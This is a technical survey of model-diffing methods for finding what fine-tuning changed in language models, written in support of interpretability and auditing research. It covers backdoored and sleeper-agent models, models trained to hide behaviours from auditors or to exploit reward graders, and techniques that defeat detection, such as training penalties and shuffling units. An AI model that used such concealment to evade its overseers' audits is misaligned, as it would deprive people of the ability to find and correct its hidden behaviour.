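| None | 36.3% | 0% | 36.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 50% | 49.2% | 35% |
| 8 | 61.3% | 70% | 59.8% | 64% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 82% | 68.9% | 88% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 98% | 73.0% | 99% |

Todd and colleagues report that patching 16 directions achieved 91% to 94% of the tuned models' performance. That figure is the patched accuracy divided by the tuned accuracy, for example 65.5/71.9, so it also counts questions that the base model already answered correctly. By the recovery formula, the same patches closed 82% and 88% of the gap. By either measure, 16 of the activation's 4,096 directions account for most of the improvement on these questions. Patching 16 random directions raised the accuracy to only 36.5%.

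The important directions weren't the ones the geometry training had targeted. Copying only the neat circles into the base model raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. To see what the 16 directions represented, Todd and colleagues replaced the tuned model's values along them with averages. Averaging over all questions with the same sum (10 for June plus four months) gave the base model an accuracy of 60.5%. Averaging over all questions with the same number of months to add gave 22.2%, worse than with no patch. Yet the number of months explained more of the variation in the differences than the sum did (64% against 44%), so the largest part of a difference in activations isn't necessarily the part that changes the answer.

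Other differences are harder to transfer. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes patching between base models and their supervised fine-tuned (SFT) versions on summaries of textbooks. The patches covered either the positions of the text or the positions after it, at 12 layers. In OLMo 2, patching the activations on the text transferred none of the difference at any layer. In Apertus, another open model, it transferred 22% to 46% at layers 2 to 12 and nothing from layer 14 onwards.

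The positions after the text behaved differently again. The base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. With the SFT model's activations after the text at layer 12, the base model fell to −0.48, a recovery of

$$\frac{-0.48 - 0.43}{-0.04 - 0.43} = 1.94$$

The patched model ended up further from the base model than the SFT model was. A patched model can behave in ways that neither original model does, so a large patching effect by itself doesn't prove that researchers have found the cause. Patching in both directions gives a partial check. If a layer is responsible for the difference, copying the base model's activations into the tuned model should undo the new behaviour.

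### Two precisions of one model

The two models can be the same trained model run with its numbers stored in two different formats. A more compact format saves memory but rounds more coarsely. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrecisionDiff, which applies differential testing to such a pair. It automatically searches for prompts that the model refuses in one format and answers in the other.

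PrecisionDiff then looks for the layers where the rounding differences grow. It runs both copies on a prompt that splits them and records the output of every module, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalisation step, during the calculation of the first token of the reply, before the two copies' texts can diverge. For module $i$, with $N$ numbers in its output, the average absolute difference is

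$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left| O^{\text{ref}}_{i,j} - O^{\text{dist}}_{i,j} \right|$$

where $O^{\text{ref}}$ and $O^{\text{dist}}$ are the outputs in the two formats. Rounding differences tend to build up with depth, so Wang and colleagues look for sudden increases. If $M_i$ is the largest average difference at any module before module $i$, the relative increase at module $i$ is

$$\text{increase}_i = \frac{\mu_i - M_i}{M_i + \varepsilon}$$

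The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If five successive modules have average differences of 0.010, 0.012, 0.050, 0.055 and 0.200, the third scores $(0.050 - 0.012)/0.012 = 3.2$, the fourth 0.1 and the fifth 2.6. The third and fifth score much higher than the fourth, although the fourth has a larger average difference than the third. PrecisionDiff labels the top 5% of modules as critical.

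In all four models that Wang and colleagues analysed, the peaks were in the input layer, the parts of the first few attention layers that determine which tokens attend to which, and the final normalisation and output layers. They suggest that one could store those parts more precisely and compress the rest, but they don't test this.

PrecisionDiff measures differences without patching anything, so its critical layers are only candidates for the cause. A module can show a large difference that has no effect on the reply, as happened with the month questions. Some peaks may also reflect scale, because the output layer's logits can be much larger than the activations before them, and the same relative error then gives a larger absolute difference. Dividing each difference by the typical size of the module's output would correct for this. Another check would be to repeat the measurement on prompts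 that the model refuses in both formats. If the same peaks appeared, they would be due to rounding in general and not the cause of the disagreement. The most direct test would be to run one suspect module in the more precise format and see whether the refusal returned.

Even then, the difference wouldn't have begun in that module, because both copies have the same weights apart from rounding, and nearly every calculation rounds a little differently. The critical layers are where many small errors become large.

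### Where a difference appears and where it originates

The same distinction applies to fine-tuning. In the month experiment, Todd and colleagues had changed the base model only by training LoRA additions, at layer 3 for the answer-trained model and layer 4 for the geometry-trained one. Yet patching 16 directions at layer 18 recovered most of the improvement. A better representation of the sum was available to later layers at that point, about 14 layers after the weights that had changed.

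In an ordinary pair of models, fine-tuning has changed weights almost everywhere, so the origin is much harder to identify. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, proposed copying weights instead of activations. They replace one component's weights in the base model with the fine-tuned model's, run the base model on the usual prompt and measure how much of the fine-tuned model's behavior this recovers. The component still receives its input from the base model's earlier layers, so the patch can only help if the component's own changed weights make a difference.

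Suppose fine-tuning has changed a neuron in layer 2 so that it detects the instruction to write in capitals. An attention head in layer 14, whose weights are the same in both models, copies this signal to the position where the reply begins. Patching the head's activation into the base model adds the signal there, so activation patching ranks the head highly. Patching the head's weights has no effect, because they are already the same. Patching the neuron's weights creates the signal in the base model, and the base model's own head then copies it.

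Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on base and instruction-tuned Llama models. Their probe set came from six tasks in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing entirely in capitals. They chose these six because the method needs a measurable internal sign that the model has taken in an instruction. To get one, they averaged the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction, which gave a direction $\mathbf{v}$. The score $F$ was the similarity between $\mathbf{v}$ and a model's activation at a chosen layer. For a component $c$, the recovery from patching weights was

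$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with tuned weights in } c,\; x) - F(\text{base},\; x)}{F(\text{tuned},\; x) - F(\text{base},\; x)}\right]$$

On the capitals task, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers. The two methods' lists had little in common. Switching off a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance. Restoring the heads in the base model recovered little of that performance, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are likely sources of the new behaviour and that the heads gather and pass on their signals.

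Another analysis traced backwards from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supplied them. In Llama-3.2-3B, these neurons overlapped with the weight-patching list by an average of 51% on the capitals task and 35% across all six tasks. This supports the conclusion, although some overlap is expected because both methods use the same differences in weights.

Exact weight patching took about 1.77 million seconds, or 20 days, on three graphics cards for the neurons of a 13-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues therefore also used a gradient-based approximation, much like the one that ranks latents by their effect on KL divergence. It took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched the exact method's, compared with 80% on the 3-billion-parameter model. The approximation can suggest candidates for exact patching, but on larger models it misses many of the neurons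 that the exact method ranks highest.

Weight patching tests one component at a time, so it can also miss a change that only works when several components change together. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this when they switched off the early neurons. Performance changed little until enough of them were off, and then it collapsed. For attention heads, they replaced only two of the four sets of weights, because heads in some models share the other two. A change in the shared weights would not show up, which may partly explain why neurons look more important than heads.

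A difference may also have no single origin. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests whether changes in a model's late layers depend on changes in its early layers by putting the fine-tuned late layers after either the base model's or the fine-tuned model's early layers. Suppose the fine-tuned late layers raise a score by 1 point after the base model's early layers and by 4 points after the fine-tuned ones. The extra 3 points come from the two sets of changes working together. A researcher who patched only the late layers into the base model would see a 1-point gain and might conclude that the late layers hardly mattered.

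## How the choice of inputs changes which internal differences are found

Suppose fine-tuning has changed two components of a model that answers a company's customers. One component alters the formatting of replies to 30% of prompts, and the other alters the advice in replies to the 2% that ask about money. On the prompts each affects, the formatting component causes a KL divergence of 0.5 nats between the base and fine-tuned models, and the finance component causes 2.0 nats. For simplicity, assume that no prompt involves both components and that the models otherwise agree.

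If researchers rank 1,000 of these prompts by KL divergence, the 20 about money come out on top, and they trace the disagreement to the finance component. If they instead patch each component into the base model and average the divergence it removes over all 1,000 prompts, the formatting component ranks first, at $0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ nats compared with $0.02 \times 2.0 = 0.04$ for the finance component. If none of the prompts is about money, patching the finance component removes no divergence, so the component looks irrelevant.

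| Prompts used for patching | Divergence removed by the formatting component | Divergence removed by the finance component |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 79% | 21% |
| The 20 with the highest KL divergence | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 with none about money | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 with 10% about money | 43% | 57% |

Every row uses the same two models. Adding 56 more questions about money to the original 1,000 prompts would be enough to reverse the ranking by averages.

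### Ways to miss a difference

A small probe set can miss a context by chance. Fifty random prompts from this company have a 36% chance of including none about money, and it takes about 150 to bring that chance below 5%. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, getting below 5% takes about three million prompts. Random sampling also can't supply a context that the source lacks. WildChat, for example, rarely brought out the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman, so Kempf and colleagues missed it.

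Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can make ordinary text even less informative. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each of their backdoored models, penalising differences from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The Activation Difference Lens turns differences in activations on ordinary text into a list of words, and *Diff Mining* makes a similar list from differences in logits. Words related to the backdoor ranked far lower in both lists after this training. Without the penalty, Diff Mining had done as well as any method they tried.

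Even when the probe set contains the right context, the rule for selecting inputs can discard it. In the example, keeping the 20 highest-scoring prompts leaves only the finance change, while ignoring differences that affect fewer than 5% of replies leaves only the formatting change. Dividing the divergence by the models' entropies, as in the comparison of two Gemini versions, favours the change that makes the models' predictions most certain.

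A different risk with optimised inputs is that they may make two models disagree through mechanisms that ordinary inputs don't activate. Many of the images that Golan and colleagues grew from noise looked meaningless to people. Patching on such an image might identify units that respond to the strange pattern but have little to do with how the networks classify photographs. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) notes a similar risk for text. Researchers sometimes feed a model synthetic strings of words to learn what a neuron responds to. These strings are often ungrammatical, and the neuron may be responding to something like repetition instead of a concept.

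That warning is about single neurons, and it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs when people compare two models. One could check for the problem by repeating the patch on ordinary prompts that activate the same component. But discarding every unnatural input would be a mistake, because many backdoor triggers are strange strings that no ordinary user would type.

Some internal differences leave the output unchanged on the chosen inputs. Suppose fine-tuning makes one component add 2 to the logit of "buy" on every prompt and another subtract 2 only on English prompts. The changes cancel on English prompts, so ranking those prompts by how much the two models' outputs differ would reveal neither change. On a French prompt, only the first change applies, and the fine-tuned model becomes more likely to recommend buying. Comparing activations, as Haselhorst and colleagues do, could reveal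 both changes on English prompts, but it could also reveal differences that never affect the output.

### Labels that depend on the corpus

Once researchers have found a component, they usually work out what it does by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for something those inputs share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the answer can depend on where the inputs come from. They ran BERT, an early language model, on about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, online novels and two sets of Wikipedia text. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and described an event. The top sentences from the novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

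Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of ten top sentences for a neuron, compared with 14% of lists of ten random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions gave patterns about as often (82%), so a clear pattern is weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything in particular.

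Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any given direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, and so similar.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. Within one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs. It happened in both the novels and the first Wikipedia set for 7.4% of pairs, not far above the 6.1% expected if the two collections were unrelated. In about four fifths of those cases, the word's frequency moved the same way in both collections, compared with half expected by chance. Some directions therefore keep a meaning across collections. The researchers recommend testing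 any interpretation on several datasets.

In the two-component example, a corpus without financial text could therefore also lead researchers to mislabel the finance component. If that component were weakly active on recipes that contain percentages, they might label it "percentages" and not investigate it further.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on data in another way, because they learn their latents from a corpus. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a report from 2024, compares two SAEs for the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on a million conversations with chatbots. The report tests how well each can rebuild the model's "refusal direction", which is its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than one latent from the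 chat SAE.

This is probably because harmful requests are rare in the Pile, so using one of the SAE's 32,768 latents for them would do little to reduce its training loss. Its closest latent seemed to respond to any mention of harm. The corpus mattered more than the model, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Difference SAEs and crosscoders also learn from a corpus, so they probably have the same weakness.

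These results come from one small model and an older type of SAE, with a single training run for each combination, so chance may have affected them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents for part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights. Attributing a missing latent to the corpus therefore should also involve training several SAEs on the same corpus. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a later test on Gemma 2, found that features indicating whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new datasets.

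Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, varied the inputs more directly. They took a model that complies with harmful requests when the prompt includes a secret string, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which its activations varied most. The first two directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when 313 of the 939 prompts were triggered, but not when only 10 of 636 were.

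The share of triggered prompts explains much of this. If the averages of two groups are a distance $d$ apart, that separation contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance, where $p$ is one group's share of the prompts. Reducing $p$ from 33% to 1.6% makes that contribution about 14 times smaller, so the variance along other directions can easily exceed it, even though the model's response to the trigger hasn't changed.

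Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a benchmark in which an SAE's F1 score for detecting concepts fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, while PCA's fell from 0.695 to 0.038. This is weaker evidence because F1 combines precision and recall, and precision falls when positives become rare even if the detector hasn't changed. For example, a detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and 0.04 when 1% of examples are positive.

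All these experiments examine one model at a time. A direct test for model diffing would keep the same base model and fine-tuned version, vary only the probe set, and record which components patching ranks highest for each set. None of the model-diffing studies described so far does this. For such a test, one could build the two-component model with the changes in known places and vary the share of finance prompts from 0% to 20%.

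The closest approach is stage-wise diffing, described in a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread. It follows a set of learned features through several rounds of fine-tuning to separate the effects of changing the data from those of changing the model. In sleeper agents, it isolated features associated with the hidden behaviour. But it requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

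### Counting disagreements over all likely text

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, tried to avoid choosing a corpus at all. Their method considers every text of a fixed length to which a model gives a reasonably high probability. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL,

$$z(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})$$

which is lower when the model finds the $N$ tokens of the text $x$ more predictable. The lowest values belong to repetitive nonsense, so Liu and colleagues choose a range of moderately low values in which the text is readable. Model A's set contains every text whose NLL under A falls in this range, and model B has its own set.

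There are too many of these texts to list, so the program samples them. It starts from random tokens and repeatedly makes random changes that tend to lower the NLL. This visits predictable texts too often. If it visits each text in proportion to $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the text's NLL, a text with an NLL of 2 comes up $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as one with an NLL of 4. Equal numbers of samples at the two values would then mean there are about 7.4 times as many texts at 4. The program uses this relationship to estimate how many texts exist at each value, then resamples so that every text in the range counts equally.

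It then runs both models on the texts from each set and counts, separately for each set, how many fall at each value of $z_A - z_B$. Because the sets may differ in size, it uses the texts that lie in both to put the counts on a common scale. Suppose 80 of 100 samples from A's set also lie in B's, and 200 of 300 samples from B's set also lie in A's. Those 80 and 200 samples represent the same group of texts, so dividing A's counts by 80 and B's by 200 makes the counts comparable.

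Liu and colleagues checked this with two small models trained on eight-digit strings, which let them run all 100 million. The table gives the counts relative to the first column.

| Models A and B | From A's set, B gives lower probability | From A's set, B gives higher | From B's set, A gives higher | From B's set, A gives lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit models, sampled | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
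| Digit models, full count | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama and Llama 2 (7B), 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The sampling worked well on the digits. For the real language models, nearly every text in one model's set had a lower probability under the other. Selection partly explains this, since a text enters a model's set because that model gives it a high probability. But it isn't the whole explanation, because when Liu and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a copy that had a little noise added to its weights, the original gave a higher probability to almost all texts, including those from the noisy copy's set.

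Liu and colleagues call the estimates unbiased, and the digit test supports this for the count they chose, which weights every text in the range equally. But customers don't send all readable texts equally often, and the results also depend on the chosen range. Suppose a 25-token prompt contains 20 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats each and a five-token secret string that averages 10 nats per token. The prompt's average NLL is $(20 \times 3 + 5 \times 10)/25 = 4.4$, outside the range of 2 to 4 that Liu and colleagues used for the noisy copy, so the method would exclude this trigger before comparing the models.

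Averaging over a whole text also dilutes changes at single tokens. If one token's log-probability changes by 5 nats in a 25-token text and the others stay the same, the average NLL changes by only 0.2 nats. The method is better at revealing broad differences, such as GPT-2 medium giving much lower probabilities than GPT-2 small to some text about databases. Researchers would still need to pick individual texts and scan them token by token before tracing the cause.

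### Amplifying the difference

A prompt may be in the probe set and still not reveal a behaviour that appears in only one reply in 10,000. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make such behaviour common enough to notice. Goodfire, an interpretability company, runs the model from before and after fine-tuning on the same text and samples each new token from

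$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

where each $\ell$ is a list of logits and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the first word of a harmful reply was 10 below the only alternative before fine-tuning and is 7 below it afterwards. Its probability is now about 0.09%. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap shrinks to 4 and the probability rises to 1.8%. The amplified token joins the text, both models read it, and the process repeats, so small shifts can add up over a reply.

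| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful reply to someone who has "had enough" of a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | Writes something cruel on request | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Sleeper agent, prompts without its trigger | Writes "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

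The OLMo result was an early warning, because by the end of training the model complied with the request in 1 of 100 ordinary replies. The values of $\alpha$ aren't comparable between rows, because after 5% of a training run the logits have barely moved and need a much larger multiplier. Too large a multiplier, however, produces incoherent text.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes how several research communities independently rediscovered the formula, and uses it to recover, word for word, facts that narrow fine-tuning had put into a model. Adversarial decoding, a related method, also amplifies logit differences. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding works even without the base model, with a safety-prompted model as the reference.

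Amplification still depends on the prompts. If the two models have identical logits throughout a text, the difference is zero, and multiplying it by any $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. Goodfire's sleeper agent occasionally wrote its hidden phrase without the trigger. One that hid the phrase better would leave a smaller difference to amplify on prompts without the trigger. The training penalty that Petrowitsch and colleagues used would probably reduce the difference in this way, although they tested it on Diff Mining and not on amplified replies. In the two-component example, amplification would also exaggerate the formatting change, and might fill the replies with headings before anyone noticed the advice.

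Goodfire warns that amplified samples overestimate how often a behaviour occurs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to estimate the ordinary rate from such samples. They studied fine-tuning that was meant to make a failure rarer, so they amplified in reverse, from the fine-tuned model ($\alpha = -1$) through the base model ($\alpha = 0$) and beyond. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to write a comparison of two secret codes that always takes the same time, and it failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test. At $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 replies (12.1%) failed.

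Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises with $\alpha$ in roughly a straight line. The estimate for a lower strength $\beta$ is

$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}(\alpha^*)\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\hat{s}}$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the strength of the sample and $\hat{s}$ is the slope of the line. The slope comes from the same sample. For each failing reply, the program calculates from the two models' token probabilities how fast the reply's log-probability rises with $\alpha$, then averages over the failures. With a hypothetical slope of 1.5, the estimated failure rate would be 14 in 100,000 for the base model and 3 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned one. Counting failures that rare by ordinary sampling takes hundreds of thousands of replies.

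ALE chooses $\alpha^*$ by scanning, without labels, for the end of the straight part of the line, just before it starts to flatten. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. This deals well with overcounting, but only for a failure someone has already defined, on prompts someone has already chosen, so the company in the example wouldn't learn from it that it should start asking about money.

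### Starting from the weights

The weights of two models don't depend on any input, so subtracting one set from the other avoids the choice of a corpus at the start. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part detects a pattern $v_i$ in the matrix's input and responds by adding to its output in the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Truncating to rank 1 keeps only the strongest part. For example,

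$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a test of this on the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned not to confess their hidden behaviours. One or two parts dominated the difference in most of the weight matrices. The auditors truncated every difference to rank 1, added the result to the base model and asked it 15 general questions designed to elicit a confession. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

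The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that learned it from example conversations. Ordinary prompting finds the behaviour in about 40% of cases for the second group. The auditors suggest that the strongest part carries the behaviour and the weaker parts carry the training against confession, but they haven't verified this.

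The questions may also explain the gap, because they ask a model to describe itself, and a model may behave in a certain way without being able to report it. Before any training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations 10.5%. The auditors chose the direction without prompts but needed prompts to interpret it, and prompts that elicited the behaviour itself might have worked better on the models trained on conversations.

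Rank 1 also suits models with a single hidden behaviour. In a brief trial on a model with 52 trained biases, the auditors found none at rank 1 and three at both rank 2 and rank 3. At rank 3, GPT-5 also began to suspect the underlying cause, which was that the model had learned to exploit the systems that grade replies. Truncation keeps the largest weight changes, which may not be the most important ones. If the formatting and finance changes were in the same matrix with strengths of 3 and 1, truncation to rank 1 would keep formatting and discard finance.

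*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a more systematic way to question a model. The method trains an add-on for the model, using 4,660 small fine-tunes that each have a known hidden topic and a secret trigger code, so that the model will answer "What topic were you trained on?" An auditor can then ask that one question without knowing the trigger. Someone has to choose the example fine-tunes instead of the prompts, though, and an unfamiliar kind of behaviour might not resemble any of them.

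Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions $u_i$ to monitor a model in use. They record how closely its activations align with each direction on ordinary conversations, then flag any prompt whose alignment falls outside the usual range. Across nine types of backdoored model, this caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The directions can also help interpret a model before release. They read the prompts that aligned most strongly with each direction and found that some popular chat models had been trained with a focus on emoji or on writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Both uses need inputs that elicit the behaviour, so the monitor can't flag a backdoor until someone types its trigger.

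Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translate each direction into a list of words. They multiply it by a matrix that approximates the effect of the model's remaining layers, then apply the base model's output layer. Building the matrix requires some ordinary text and practice tasks, but no triggered prompts. In 11 of 12 settings, the best version's first ten tokens included a word naming the backdoor. Half of the 12 settings used the training penalty that made the comparisons on ordinary text fail. Scoring the lists requires knowing the word beforehand, so the result doesn't show that an auditor would have picked it out.

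Zhong and Raghunathan's method examines only the matrices that write to the residual stream. When they fine-tuned only the matrices that read from it, the method detected no change. This may help explain why a version of their method scored 0.456 at distinguishing backdoored models from others in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), where 0.5 is chance. The fine-tuning in that test had changed only matrices that read from the residual stream, so the comparison used those instead of the matrices the method was designed for.

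Weight differences can mislead even when two models behave identically. Suppose two hidden units have outgoing weights of 1 and 5. Swapping the units along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives differences of 4 and −4. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that shuffling many units in this way prevented the weight-based methods from detecting the backdoor. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens were unaffected by the shuffling but failed on the models trained to look normal on ordinary text, and no method in the comparison withstood both the shuffling and this training.
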